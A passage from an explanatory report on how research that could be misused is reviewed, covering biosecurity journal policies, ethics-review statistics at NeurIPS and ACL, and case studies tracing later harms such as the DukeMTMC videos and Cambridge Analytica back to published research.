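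The NSABB has reviewed only the most prominent cases. Reviewing papers was not officially part of its job, according to Scientific American's *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu*, but NIH occasionally asked it to. By July 2016 it had reviewed six manuscripts, and journals eventually published all of them. Two described the virus behind the 1918 flu pandemic, one compared smallpox genomes, one was about an anthrax vaccine, and the other two were the H5N1 papers. The board thought the vaccine paper might count as dual-use research of concern as written, but probably would not once the authors corrected its scientific flaws.

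Few journals had a written dual-use policy when researchers first surveyed them. David Resnik and colleagues contacted 400 randomly chosen life-science journals, and 155 replied. Only 7.7% had a written policy, and 5.8% had reviewed a dual-use paper in the previous five years, according to *One Study, Two Paths*. One editor had handled such papers without having heard the term "dual use". In a 2011 survey of 127 chief editors, nearly three-quarters accepted a responsibility to consider biosecurity, but only 11 had experience reviewing for it. Nine in ten of the journals without a policy had no plans to write one.

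Policies have since become more common, at least among leading journals. Hurst and Bobier recently found that roughly half of the top life-science journals had a relevant policy, compared with 22% of AI journals. Some of the apparent rise may be because the study looked at top journals instead of a random sample. The AI figure is more worrying because a paper like Urbina's may have no other reviewer who is supposed to think about misuse.

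Rappert suggests several reasons why reviewers flag so little. They usually assume a study has benefits but expect someone to demonstrate its risks. They also judge papers one at a time, and each paper tends to add only a little to what earlier ones revealed. Few reviewers have the security intelligence or training to judge what an attacker could do. Editors at the 2008 meeting did not want to be the only gatekeepers and asked for checks from the start of each project.

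Scientists may also deal with some risks before any reviewer sees them. In a 2007 survey of members of the American Association for the Advancement of Science, nearly one in six respondents said they had changed their research because of worries about bioterrorism, for example by altering what they published or whom they worked with. Only 16% of those contacted completed the survey, and those worried about bioterrorism were probably more likely to respond. Still, if even a few per cent of scientists do this, they change far more projects than journals do.

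### No confirmed disasters

In the literature it reviewed for its 2026 report, GAO found no incident "definitively" caused by gain-of-function research of concern, which counts against the most alarming predictions. The H5N1 papers have been publicly available since 2012, and no pandemic has been traced to them.

But GAO found only 11 relevant publications from 2019 to 2024, seven of them commentaries and two of them research articles, and added a handful of policy reports. These publications mostly discussed risks and benefits rather than searching systematically for accidents and attacks. Investigators often cannot establish how an outbreak began, so "definitively" is a demanding standard. GAO's definition also covered only microorganisms, which left out chemical design software.

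A clean record is also weak evidence about the risk of rare disasters. Suppose the chance of a disaster from such research was the same every year, and none occurred in the 14 years after the H5N1 papers. Even with a yearly risk as high as 19%, there would be a one in twenty chance of 14 years without a disaster. The record can rule out an average of one disaster every two years, but not one every decade, and a single engineered pandemic could kill millions of people.

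Reviewers also can't take much credit for the absence of confirmed disasters, because they allowed all five of these experiments to be published. If nobody has misused them, a more likely explanation is that the work is hard to repeat, few people want to start a pandemic, or the papers were less useful to an attacker than critics feared.

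## Ethics review at AI conferences

IRBs and biosafety committees rarely review AI research, so the ethics reviewers at AI conferences are often the only outsiders asked to consider how someone might misuse a result.

NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, first tried ethics review in 2020. The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), whose conferences cover software for human language, adopted a code of ethics the same year and set up similar reviews. The organisers publish far more about their results than US agencies do about dual-use review. One experiment they published allows a very rough estimate of how many worrying papers reviewers overlook.

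### From checklist to decision

Suppose a team submits a paper to NeurIPS about a program that can copy anyone's voice from a few seconds of speech. The team first completes a checklist, which in 2021 asked, among other things, whether they had discussed any potential negative effects on society. They could answer no, and the organisers did not treat a missing discussion as grounds for rejection.

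Several volunteers then judge the paper's technical merit. Any of them can flag it for ethics review by ticking a box and choosing a type of concern. The area chair, who oversees the reviews of a batch of papers, can also flag it. Ethics reviewers normally don't see a paper that nobody flags.

NeurIPS's *2024 Ethics Reviewers Guidelines* (2024) require ethics reviewers to "validate or disprove" each flagged concern. For the voice program, they would consider how serious the danger of fraud or faked recordings is and whether the authors have done enough about it. Authors do not have to eliminate the risk. Reviewers can also suggest precautions and raise concerns that nobody flagged. At ACL conferences, ethics chairs look at the flags first and send only some of the papers for full review.

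Under the current rules, set out by NeurIPS (2026) in May, ethics reviewers only advise the program chairs, who run the selection of papers and make the final decisions. The chairs may reject a paper that has "grossly violated" the conference's code of ethics, but they rarely do. NeurIPS asked each ethics reviewer to take up to five papers, with a main review period of two weeks in July. It does not publicly identify flagged papers, and authors decide whether to publish the ethics reviews of their accepted papers. This protects authors from blame over a mistaken flag, but it also hides much of the evidence on how well the reviewers judge.

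Ethics review at AI conferences is better designed than US dual-use review in one respect, because it doesn't rely on scientists to refer their own projects when those projects might suffer. But it relies on volunteers to notice the danger, and they have other papers to review and may have no training in ethics or security. Unlike Stanford's Ethics and Society Review, it also takes place after the work is finished, so it can change the paper but seldom the research.

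### How many papers reviewers flag

*A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process* (Bengio, Raji and colleagues, 2021) reports that reviewers flagged 265 of 9,122 submissions, or 2.9%. By 2024 the number had risen to 958 of 17,491 (NeurIPS, 2024). The 2025 fact sheet gives the number of ethics reviewers but not the number of flagged papers (NeurIPS, 2025).

| NeurIPS | Submissions | Flagged | Share flagged | Ethics reviewers |
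|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 9,122 | 265 | 2.9% | 105 |
| 2022 | 10,858 | 474 | 4.4% | 128 |
| 2023 | 13,321 | 502 | 3.8% | 396 |
| 2024 | 17,491 | 958 | 5.5% | 377 |
| 2025 | 21,575 | Not given | Not given | 641 |

The submission figures for 2021 and 2025 cover only the main part of the conference, while those for the other years include a separate track for datasets. The 2022 count of flagged papers is also uncertain. *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2022 Ethics Review Process* (Luccioni, Raji and colleagues, 2022) counted 500, but NeurIPS (2023) later gave 474.

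In 2024, conference reviewers flagged about one paper in 18 for ethics concerns. Biology editors at the Nature group had flagged about one in 2,600, but they were looking for misuse, whereas conference reviewers also flag missing consent, biased data and even plagiarism. When the conference rate fell in 2023, the organisers believed that researchers were taking ethics more seriously, but it then rose to its highest level yet. A change in the rate could come from riskier research, clearer instructions or less attentive reviewers, and it is impossible to tell which from the totals alone.

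Ethics flags seldom change whether a paper is accepted. In 2021 the NeurIPS chairs accepted eight papers on condition that the authors made changes for ethical reasons, and all eight eventually appeared. The chairs rejected one main-track paper on ethical grounds because they thought the authors could not make the necessary changes in time. The datasets track also rejected one of its ten flagged papers, partly for ethical reasons.

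That year, the conference accepted 16% of flagged papers, compared with 25.6% of all submissions, and authors withdrew 29% of flagged papers, compared with 20%. But some reviewers had flagged papers because they disliked them, so the lower acceptance rate may reflect the papers' quality more than their ethics.

The ACL conferences have rejected few papers on ethical grounds either. At the 2021 meeting of ACL's North American chapter, NAACL, reviewers flagged 143 of the 1,797 papers in the main track, or 8%. The ethics chairs dropped flags that seemed mistaken and sent 113 papers, including some from two smaller tracks, to their committee, according to NAACL (2021). Of the 30 papers that still had a chance of acceptance, the chairs thought 11 were acceptable as they stood and 15 were acceptable with changes, and they recommended rejecting four.

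ACL's *2024Q3 Reports* (2024) gives more recent figures. Reviewers flagged 391 papers for that year's main ACL conference, but the ethics chairs thought only 75 needed a full ethics review. Authors withdrew some of these, and chairs rejected others for unrelated reasons. Of the 56 that completed the review, one had no ethical issue, 24 had minor issues and 27 had major ones. The committee recommended rejecting the remaining four.

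ACL shares a reviewing service with related conferences, and authors decide after the reviews whether to submit to a particular one. Only one of the four papers that the committee wanted to reject went on to ACL, which turned it down. The other three could still be submitted elsewhere, as the rejected smallpox paper had been. Seven papers with major issues also went on to ACL, which accepted three of them after considering the authors' replies.

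### Misuse among the other concerns

NeurIPS has published the reasons for flags in three years. A paper can appear in several rows, and the figures cover only the main track.

| Reason for the flag | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful applications or impact | 52 | 47 | 76 |
| Discrimination, bias or unfairness | 34 | 47 | 122 |
| Privacy and security, including consent | 51 | 63 | 91 |
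| Legal compliance, including copyright | 28 | 17 | 39 |
| Research practice, including board approval | 30 | 30 | 61 |
| Inadequate evaluation of data or algorithms | 22 | 35 | 83 |
| Research integrity, including plagiarism | 47 | 56 | 63 |
| All flagged papers | 265 | 362 | 395 |

The first row, which comes closest to misuse, accounts for 20% of flagged papers in 2021, 13% in 2022 and 19% in 2023. But it also includes harmful uses that are lawful in many places, such as police profiling. Some security flags may concern misuse too, such as those for papers that explain how to attack a system people already use. The number of flags for misuse alone is therefore unknown.

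Discrimination can also be a downstream harm, though usually an unintended one. The number of flags for it nearly tripled between 2022 and 2023. Part of the rise may be due to reviewers having to name at least one concern in 2023, whereas in 2022 they flagged 80 papers without naming any.

Most of the other rows concern how researchers carried out their work, such as whether the people in a dataset consented, whether a website's terms allowed the team to copy its contents, and whether an IRB approved the study. Reviewers can usually check the answers. Plagiarism was also on the 2021 form, but it has nothing to do with downstream harm, and Bengio and colleagues called its inclusion an error. NeurIPS now handles plagiarism and fraud under a separate code of conduct.

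The cases that affected decisions at NAACL were also mostly about consent and data. In 2021, its program chairs accepted seven papers conditionally and eventually let in six of them. NAACL's *Program Chairs Comments on Ethics Review Process* (2021) explains that most of the conditions concerned research on people, IRB approval and websites' terms of service. The chairs concluded that IRBs and university lawyers should settle such matters before authors submit a paper, rather than leaving them to a conference committee.

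That is good advice for consent and data, because an IRB has months to discuss a study with the researchers and can change it before it begins. It doesn't work well for misuse, which IRBs are not supposed to weigh under federal rules. The chairs acknowledged that boards would need educating about AI's effects on society, but this would not change the rules.

ACL's guidance on misuse is inconsistent. Its *Ethical Reviewing Recommendations* include dual use among the problems ethics reviewers should look for. One example review criticises a program that could reveal people's sexual orientation, and suggests that the best the researchers can do is promise not to release the model, data or code. Yet the same guidance limits the ethics chairs to issues "in the execution of the research", which would exclude most misuse.

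A second limit is the definition of a substantial ethical issue. *ACL ARR Ethics Review Flagging Guidelines* (Alikhani and Prabhakaran, 2024) defines it as one that increases the risk of harm "outside the current norms" of the field. This means authors don't have to justify the practices of their whole field. But if every laboratory in a field publishes better ways to fake a voice, no single paper departs from the norm, and reviewers could pass all of them.

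### The same papers before two committees

In 2021 the NeurIPS program chairs tested how consistent their reviewers were. They picked 10% of the submissions at random and gave each one to two separate committees of reviewers and chairs, who did not know about the experiment. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) analysed the 882 papers still under review when authors received their first comments.

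The chairs mainly wanted to compare decisions to accept or reject, but they also published the numbers of ethics flags.

| | Copy flagged | Copy not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original flagged | 3 | 20 | 23 |
| Original not flagged | 19 | 840 | 859 |
| Total | 22 | 860 | 882 |

The two committees flagged papers 45 times in total, and in 39 of those cases (87%) the other committee did not flag the same paper. Whether a paper received an ethics review therefore depended heavily on who read it.

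The organisers went no further than reporting the overlap. The statistics below are new calculations from their counts.

Reviewers flagged 23 of the 882 originals. If the other committees had chosen their 22 papers at random, they would on average have picked about 0.6 of the same ones (22 × 23 ÷ 882), but they picked three. An overlap of three or more would occur by chance less than 2% of the time, so the committees probably recognised some of the same problems.

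Cohen's kappa is a standard way to measure agreement after allowing for luck. The two sides made the same choice on 843 of the 882 papers (95.6%), which sounds impressive. But nearly all of these were papers that neither side flagged, and committees flagging at random at the same rates would have agreed on 95.0%. Kappa divides the improvement over luck by the largest improvement possible:

kappa = (0.956 − 0.950) ÷ (1 − 0.950) ≈ 0.11

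When two committees decided whether to accept or reject the same papers, their kappa was about 0.34, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance would produce. Comparing this with their agreement on ethical problems is a little unfair, because people find it harder to agree on rare things. The committees also had to choose a few outstanding papers for special presentation. One committee chose 29 and the other 25, but only three papers were chosen by both. Reviewers were about as inconsistent in spotting ethical problems as in spotting the best work.

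The overlap can also provide an estimate of what both sides missed, using a method that ecologists call capture-recapture. To count the fish in a pond, they catch some, mark them, put them back and later make a second catch. If three of the 22 fish in the second catch have marks, then the first catch probably took about three in every 22 fish in the pond. The first catch was 23 fish, so the total is:

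23 × 22 ÷ 3 ≈ 169

About 169 of the 882 conference papers could therefore have received a flag, and each side found about 13% of them. If all 169 deserved closer review, 13% would be an estimate of the reviewers' sensitivity.

The estimate is fragile, partly because it depends on an overlap of just three papers. An overlap of two would have given an estimate of 253, and an overlap of five would have given 101.

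False alarms also make the estimate too high. Two careless reviewers are unlikely to flag the same harmless paper, so their mistakes lengthen both lists without adding to the overlap. In 2021, both ethics reviewers found no issue in about 35% of the papers that had two ethics reviews. Removing that share of flags from each list, and assuming the three shared flags were correct, leaves 15 and 14 papers. The estimate then falls to 15 × 14 ÷ 3, or 70 papers, of which each side found about a fifth.

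The method also assumes that every paper is equally easy to flag, but a paper on recognising faces in a crowd is easier to flag than an abstract mathematics paper with a dangerous use. Both committees will tend to find the obvious papers, which increases the overlap and, in contrast to the previous effect, makes the estimate of missed papers too low. Suppose that anyone would have flagged the three shared papers. Without them, the lists of 20 and 19 papers have nothing in common, and the formula cannot set an upper limit on how many papers both committees missed.

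These errors could partly cancel out, but nobody knows how large each one is. The 13% figure is therefore not a reliable estimate of the sensitivity of conference review. It is even less reliable for misuse, because the organisers did not publish the reasons for these flags. Still, even the estimate that allows for false alarms implies that a committee misses about four in five papers that deserve a flag.

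### Papers that a keyword search found

In 2021, the organisers found more direct evidence that reviewers had missed problems. Late in the process, the program chairs searched the submissions for certain words and found papers on surveillance and on generating faces or voices that no reviewer had flagged. They also found papers that used datasets that their creators had withdrawn for ethical reasons. Bengio and colleagues do not say how many such papers there were, but they urge future chairs to run these searches early and automatically. Luccioni and colleagues describe a 2022 search for terms such as "surveillance" and "facial recognition", which again found papers with clear ethical issues that reviewers had overlooked.

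People had argued about face recognition for years, and most of the 2021 ethics reviewers would have recognised the problem at once, but the papers were not referred to them. A simple keyword search can partly correct this, though it can find only dangers that somebody has already thought to list. The words that found surveillance papers would not have found the drug-design program that proposed nerve agents.

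As submissions grow, individual reviewers become less reliable at referring papers for ethics review. NeurIPS received more than twice as many submissions in 2025 as in 2020. Its *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) says that this growth makes it more likely that less experienced people will handle a paper, and that existing reviewers may not be qualified to judge some new topics. Reviewers who have trouble following a method will also have trouble seeing how it could be misused.

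Many of the flags that reviewers raise are of little help. Luccioni and colleagues found that reviewers gave no type of concern for 115 of the 419 flagged papers in the main track, and 103 of those 115 had no apparent ethical problem. Alikhani and Prabhakaran complained that a "huge majority" of flagged papers in the ACL system came without a proper reason. Requiring an explanation would save the ethics chairs a good deal of work, though it might also discourage reviewers whose suspicions are vague but correct.

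### When ethics reviewers disagree

Specialists also disagree, though less than the technical reviewers do. Of the NeurIPS papers that two ethics reviewers examined in 2021, both saw an ethical issue in about 39%, neither did in 35%, and they disagreed on the remaining 26%. They agreed about three-quarters of the time, when chance alone would produce agreement about half the time. This gives a kappa of roughly 0.5, compared with 0.11 for the technical reviewers' original flags. The two figures measure different tasks, because the ethics reviewers' papers had already been selected, but they suggest that referral is less consistent than the specialists' judgement.

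The ethics reviewers found it harder to agree on whether authors had dealt with a problem. For about 35% of the papers, one reviewer said the authors had failed to acknowledge the issue and the other said they had acknowledged it adequately. Many reviewers also found they could not judge this without reading the whole paper, which they had little time to do.

Some disagreement reflects different views of what one paper can be responsible for. Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues, in *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews*, studied the 96 public ethics reviews from 2021. In 14 of them, the reviewer described the problem as common to the paper's field. One reviewer argued that an image-generation method could be misused, but that this was true of similar methods and should not prevent acceptance. Others thought that authors still had to discuss a shared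 problem in detail.

Both positions are defensible. Rejecting one team's paper for a danger that hundreds of others also create would be unfair and would hardly reduce the risk. Yet if reviewers always reason this way, a field can become steadily more dangerous without anyone being held responsible. Biology reviewers face the same difficulty.

The reviewers' backgrounds may also affect which dangers they recognise. Of the 105 ethics reviewers in 2021, 92 had expertise in discrimination and fairness, 47 in harmful applications and 34 in privacy and security. None of the seven categories of expertise specifically covered weapons or crime. Such a group is well equipped to notice that a face-recognition system works badly for some people, but perhaps less equipped to notice that a kidnapper could use it.

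### What authors write about misuse

Authors know their own methods better than any reviewer, so conferences have also asked them to describe the risks. In 2020 NeurIPS required an impact statement with every paper. *AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) collected the statements from all 1,898 accepted papers. Half were no longer than 138 words, and about 10% of authors effectively declined to write one, usually by stating that it did not apply to their work. Authors declined in a quarter of the papers on theory, but in only 2% of those on applications.

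Few authors seem to have written about malicious users. The word "malicious" appeared 113 times across all the statements, so at most 6% of them contained it. "Surveillance" appeared 79 times, while "privacy" appeared 403 times and "medical" 238. Word counts are a crude measure, since an author can describe a fraudster without using the word "malicious". Ashurst and colleagues also found that the statements used more words for good effects than for bad ones.

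Most authors put little effort into their statements. In a survey that Ashurst and colleagues cite, the vast majority had spent less than two hours on their statement, and nearly half had spent less than one. Only 16% had asked anyone outside their team for help. The longest statement, at 4,337 words, was in OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, an early large language model. It discussed misuse in detail, and the paper's authors included people whose main contribution was to analyse such risks, which most academic teams could not afford.

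In 2021 NeurIPS stopped requiring a separate statement on social impact and asked authors to concentrate on negative effects. Liu and colleagues found that only 768 of the 2,334 accepted papers (33%) discussed social impact. They closely read a random sample of 231 of these discussions and found that authors mentioned malicious users in 33 (14%). If the sample was typical, authors mentioned malicious users in about 110 of all accepted papers (less than 5%).

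A low rate of misuse warnings is not necessarily a failure, because much of the work at NeurIPS is mathematics with no obvious criminal use, and a warning in every such paper would be worthless. The statements that did mention misuse tended to repeat a short list of dangers, mainly faked videos, false news and surveillance. Some raised biochemical weapons. Liu and colleagues objected that authors who mention such a serious harm should explain why the benefits outweigh it.

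Few authors explained what to do about the harms they named. Of the 231 discussions, 26 (11%) proposed a way to reduce some harm, and five (2%) described a step the authors had already taken. One team wrote that nobody should be able to use its method for any purpose with negative effects on society, but that statement does little to prevent such use. Others left the problem to users or to later research.

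A statement that a method "could be misused" gives a reviewer very little to judge. It would be more useful to specify who might misuse the method, what else that person would need, and which details make misuse easier. In the voice-copying paper, the team might write that a fraudster needs only a short recording and an ordinary computer, and that they will therefore withhold the finished model. Such detail could also instruct a fraudster, but authors can send the most sensitive parts to the reviewers in confidence.

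### Whether the process educates researchers

The organisers would say that much of this criticism holds them to a standard they never adopted. Bengio and colleagues described the 2021 reviews as "educational, not prohibitive". They gave ethics reviews to papers with little chance of acceptance so that the authors could learn from the feedback. NAACL's ethics chairs did the same and thought it impossible, or at least extremely impractical, to catch every paper that someone might consider unethical. They wanted researchers to think about ethics at the start of their next project.

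This is a reasonable aim, especially for a conference, because rejecting a paper that is already online would do little to stop misuse. A researcher who learns to notice a danger, however, may choose a safer project the following year. Luccioni and colleagues also say that Microsoft, DeepMind and Stanford cited the NeurIPS process as a motivation for their own reviews. Those reviews could influence research much earlier.

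There is some evidence that authors respond to ethics reviews. In 2021, they replied to 140 of 452 reviews, or 31%. Among the public reviews that Liu and colleagues studied, authors replied to 56 of 96, and in all 56 replies they were willing to adopt at least some of the suggestions. One team agreed to replace a dataset that its creators had withdrawn. Another promised to discuss the risk that its work could help people copy a private AI model, and to suggest ways to prevent such attacks.

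But these were mostly authors whose papers the conference had accepted, and they had good reason to be agreeable. The reviewers had also asked for fairly little. Two-thirds of the reviews suggested adding material, and only 6% suggested removing any. About half asked authors to identify or discuss a problem, while 27% asked for steps to reduce the harm. An added paragraph about fraud, for example, may help honest readers, but it will not make fraud any harder to commit. Nobody checked before acceptance whether authors had kept their promises, except for the few papers the chairs accepted conditionally.

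Security research offers a more practical remedy. NeurIPS and ACL have both received papers that describe attacks on AI systems already in use. The ACL ethics committee advised such authors to tell the company about the weakness before publication and give it a chance to make repairs. This can prevent harm even though the paper still appears, but only when somebody can repair the weakness, which is seldom possible with a program that fakes voices.

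There is little evidence that requiring impact statements had a lasting educational effect. In 2020, when NeurIPS required them, about 90% of accepted papers included at least an attempt at one. A year later, without the requirement, only a third included any discussion of their impact. These figures come from two studies that used different methods, and some authors may have thought the new checklist was enough. Even so, the drop suggests that writing one statement did not get most researchers into the habit of discussing impact.

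The datasets track looks more encouraging. Its share of flagged papers fell from 25% in 2022 to 11% in 2023, even though submissions more than doubled, and the organisers welcomed the drop. Authors may have learned to document consent and privacy, which were the usual problems in that track. Those lessons are easy to turn into a checklist, but learning to foresee misuse is harder. No published study has followed authors after an ethics review to see whether they chose or designed their next project differently.

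## Known misuses traced back to the research behind them

Review bodies rarely check what became of the research they approved. An investigator can start with a harm, find the research that contributed to it, and ask who reviewed that research and what they could have known. Four cases, involving recreational drugs, video surveillance, political advertising and fake sexual images, show several ways review can fail. They cannot show how often it fails, because people looked for them after something had gone wrong.

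### Legal highs copied from chemistry journals

The American chemist David Nichols spent decades studying how psychedelic drugs and ecstasy affect the brain. One compound he studied, MTA, later turned up as a street drug. By 2002 six people had died after taking it, according to KUNC's *Chemist Laments Illicit Drugmakers' Use Of His Discoveries* (2011). Nichols admitted in *Legal highs*, a January 2011 essay in *Nature*, that some of this research "could be causing real harm".

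The evidence linking the journals to the drug trade is unusually strong because a manufacturer admitted using published research. Nichols told Laura Sanders of *Science News* about a newspaper interview with a European maker of legal highs, drugs that differ just enough from banned ones to escape the law. The man said he searched the scientific literature and found Nichols's work "particularly valuable". The evidence of deaths concerns MTA, though, not that man's products, and some of the six people who died may also have taken other drugs.

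John Huffman, a chemist at Clemson University, made hundreds of synthetic cannabinoids, compounds that act on the same brain receptors as cannabis, as research tools. Manufacturers copied several of them, sprayed them on dried herbs and sold the result under names such as Spice. One of the best known, JWH-018, can be traced to Huffman by the initials in its name. It is hard to say how much harm any one compound did, because buyers seldom knew what was in the packet.

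No review board was responsible for preventing this misuse, so the first of the five conditions for preventing a later harm was not met. IRBs, biosafety committees and dual-use reviewers do not normally review this kind of chemistry, as with the drug-design program that proposed poisons. If the researchers tested a compound on rats, an animal-care committee would ask about the rats' welfare.

A reviewer with a wider remit could have recognised the general danger, since illicit drug makers had been searching the journals for decades. Predicting which compounds they would choose would have been much harder. Flagging every paper on a mood-altering compound would have meant flagging much of the research on depression and addiction.

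Refusing to publish Nichols's or Huffman's papers might also have changed little. The journalist Andy Extance reports that more than 560 drugs that were legal when they first appeared have come onto the market since the mid-2000s. Nichols and Fantegrossi think synthetic cannabinoid products would probably never have appeared if cannabis had been legal and easy to buy. If demand was the main cause, manufacturers who could not find one recipe would have looked for another, which might have been safer or deadlier.

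### The Duke campus videos

In March 2014, researchers at Duke University filmed about 2,000 people as they walked across campus between classes. They recorded 85 minutes of video on each of eight cameras to study how software can follow people from one camera to the next. In 2016 they published a paper about the dataset, DukeMTMC, and anyone could download the data from a public website.

Duke's IRB had approved filming in a "defined indoor space" and sharing the data only with researchers who asked for it, according to The Duke Chronicle's *A Duke study recorded thousands of students’ faces* (2019). The team instead filmed outdoors and put no restrictions on access. The board investigated only after press reports in 2019, and Duke took the website down that April.

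Carlo Tomasi, the professor in charge, apologised in *Video analysis research at Duke* (2019), a letter published in The Duke Chronicle. The team had put up posters at the entrances to the area, with contact details for anyone who wanted their images erased, and nobody had asked. Tomasi had believed that the project was following the board's guidance, but he had failed to consult the board at critical points and wrote that the board was "not to be blamed".

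In *Duke MTMC Dataset*, Harvey (2021) examined more than 100 research papers to trace who had used the dataset's videos. The users included the Chinese surveillance companies Hikvision, Megvii, SenseTime and CloudWalk, as well as two Chinese military academies and Microsoft. The US Department of Homeland Security also carried out or supported work with the videos. Many of the papers were about person re-identification, which means recognising the same pedestrian on different cameras.

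The people on campus certainly lost control of their images. There is weaker evidence for the more serious allegation, that the data helped China to persecute the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority. *Expert Report Presented to the Uyghur Tribunal* (Healy, 2021) described how Chinese companies developed software to detect Uyghur faces, and devoted a section to Hikvision. But recognising a pedestrian on a second camera is a different task from guessing someone's ethnic group, and a paper that uses a dataset does not prove that a company's product depended on it. A Duke spokesman said the university had "no way of knowing" how people had used the data.

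The board could have foreseen surveillance as a use in 2014, since the project was about tracking people across cameras and the US Army helped fund it. The creators named surveillance and security applications in a 2017 paper. That year *DukeMTMC4ReID*, which introduced a new dataset made from the same videos, attributed the boom in re-identification research to its use in security and surveillance. The board would have found it much harder to foresee which governments and companies would download the videos. Peng, Mathur and Narayanan similarly argue in *Facial recognition datasets are being widely used despite being taken down* that creators of a dataset cannot easily predict particular harmful uses, but can reasonably expect that some may occur and restrict access accordingly.

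Under the Common Rule, the board was not supposed to weigh surveillance by strangers. But its ordinary privacy conditions would have limited that surveillance too, because users would have had to request access, and Duke could have listed them and refused some. The fifth condition failed because nobody checked whether the researchers had kept to what the board approved, although the website was public and a check would have taken a few minutes.

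By the time Duke took the videos down, it was too late to recall the data. Peng and colleagues found at least 135 papers published after the takedown that used the videos. At least 116 of them relied on derived datasets, which other researchers had made from the original and some of which remained online.

### Facebook likes and Cambridge Analytica

In 2013 Michal Kosinski and two colleagues showed that software could predict personality, political views and other private traits from the pages people had liked on Facebook. They warned in their paper that companies and governments could do this without people's consent. A year later SCL, the political consultancy best known for its Cambridge Analytica brand, set out to predict American voters' traits in the same way.

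SCL's supplier was Aleksandr Kogan, a psychologist at the University of Cambridge. He described the arrangement to British members of parliament in the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee's *Oral evidence* (2018). In 2013 his laboratory built a simple Facebook app to collect data for academic papers. In 2014 he renamed it, gave it commercial terms of service and used the same code to collect new data through a private company. SCL paid three to four dollars each for about 200,000 people to take a personality survey and log in through the app. It later paid £230,000 for predictions of people's personalities.

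The app also collected data about users' friends, who had not taken the survey. Facebook estimated that the app gathered data on up to 87 million people, according to the British data-protection regulator (ICO, 2020). SCL eventually received data or scores for about 30 million American voters.

SCL clearly drew on academic research for the idea of predicting personality from likes, and it hired an academic who worked on the subject. The regulator thought the method seemed to build on Kogan's earlier work. *Shadowy puppet masters or snake oil salesmen?* (Sutton, 2018) quotes a press report that Kogan's app drew heavily on an earlier one. But Kogan denied selling any data collected for the university, and the regulator found that SCL mostly used standard algorithms from free software libraries. A competent analyst could have done much the same without reading Kosinski's paper.

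The loss of privacy is well documented, but any effect on an election is unproven, and it is doubtful that the predictions swayed many voters. They were probably much less accurate for new people than for those whose data SCL had used to build its models, and some of SCL's own staff were sceptical. The regulator suspected that campaigns had used some of the data, possibly in the 2016 presidential election, but could not establish which data or in which campaign. It concluded that SCL could not have used Kogan's data in the Brexit referendum, because the data covered American voters.

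Kogan's academic projects needed ethical approval from the university, but the company's work did not go through that process. Times Higher Education's *Cambridge response to Facebook data scandal 'inadequate'* (2018) reports a critic's complaint that the university had failed to live up to its own ethics code. In 2015, after SCL had begun to receive the data, Kogan asked for permission to use it in academic research, and the reviewers refused, according to the University of Cambridge (2018). Their refusal could not stop the commercial use. The second condition had failed because the reviewers never saw the project that did the harm.

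Facebook came closer to stopping Kogan's data collection. In May 2014 he asked to keep his app's wide access to user data for longer than new rules allowed. Facebook refused, but it left the app running for a grace period of about a year, and he went on collecting. Facebook had noticed a problem but used only part of its power to act on it.

Even an attentive ethics committee might have found nothing alarming in the academic work. When members of parliament asked Kogan about a study of friendships between countries, he said that any application was "quite downstream" and would need much more research, which was a fair answer about that study. The danger came when a researcher with the same skills found a paying customer. A committee that reviews one project at a time has little chance of noticing such a change.

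### Image generators and fake sexual images

People now use image generators to make sexual pictures of real people without their consent. This clearly harms the victims, but the harm is hard to trace to a particular publication because every generator combines many methods and datasets.

Researchers used LAION-400M, a collection of about 400 million captioned pictures from the web, to train an early version of the method behind Stable Diffusion, an open-weight image generator released in August 2022. Users soon adapted Stable Diffusion to produce sexual images, including images of real people. Face-swapped pornographic videos, made with other methods, had circulated since 2017, but the new generator let users create sexual images from a written description.

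*Multimodal datasets* (October 2021), an audit of LAION-400M, gave an early warning that the dataset contained misogyny and pornography. It recommended a stricter licence to limit use outside research, but did not ask the creators to withdraw the dataset, partly because researchers had so little access to others like it. The warning mostly concerned the dataset's contents rather than what a user could do to a classmate or colleague with the finished generator. A reviewer who knew about the face-swapped videos could have connected those contents to that kind of misuse.

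The pictures were already public, so an IRB would not normally have reviewed the project. Reviewers at a conference could have asked for a discussion of misuse, but neither they nor the auditors had any control over the later release of the model. Outsiders recognised part of the danger, but the fourth condition failed because none of them could change the outcome.

### Computer-vision papers and surveillance patents

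Individual cases cannot show how often research is put to harmful use. The nearest thing to a systematic follow-up is *The Surveillance AI Pipeline* (Kalluri, Agnew and colleagues, 2023), a study of computer vision, the branch of AI that interprets images. It linked more than 19,000 papers from one leading conference, CVPR, between 1990 and 2020 to more than 23,000 patents that cited them. *Nature* published a later version in 2025.

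In one of two analyses, a team of six researchers read 100 papers published since 2010 and 100 patents that cited them, and recorded the most specific kind of human data that each document targeted. Half of the documents had more than one reader, and the readers settled any differences by discussion.

| Data targeted | Papers (%) | Patents (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Parts of the body, such as faces | 35 | 27 |
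| Whole bodies | 36 | 38 |
| Human spaces, such as homes and streets | 18 | 16 |
| Other personal traces, such as preferences | 1 | 5 |
| Not specified | 9 | 13 |
| Only non-human data | 1 | 1 |

The first four rows add up to 90% of papers and 86% of patents, the same figures as in *Big Brother IS watching you!*, Scimex's press release for the *Nature* article. The readers also noticed that authors often called people "objects", so a paper about detecting pedestrians might mention only "objects". A conference reviewer who relied on the abstract could easily miss this, as could a keyword search.

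For the whole collection, a program searched the patents for 57 words and phrases and counted a patent as surveillance if it contained any of them. Among papers cited by at least one patent, the share cited by a surveillance patent rose from 50% in the 1990s to 79% in the 2010s. The number of papers cited by surveillance patents rose more than fivefold. Much of that increase reflects general growth in patents that cite this research, since the number of papers cited by any patent rose 3.5-fold, while the surveillance share rose only 1.6-fold.

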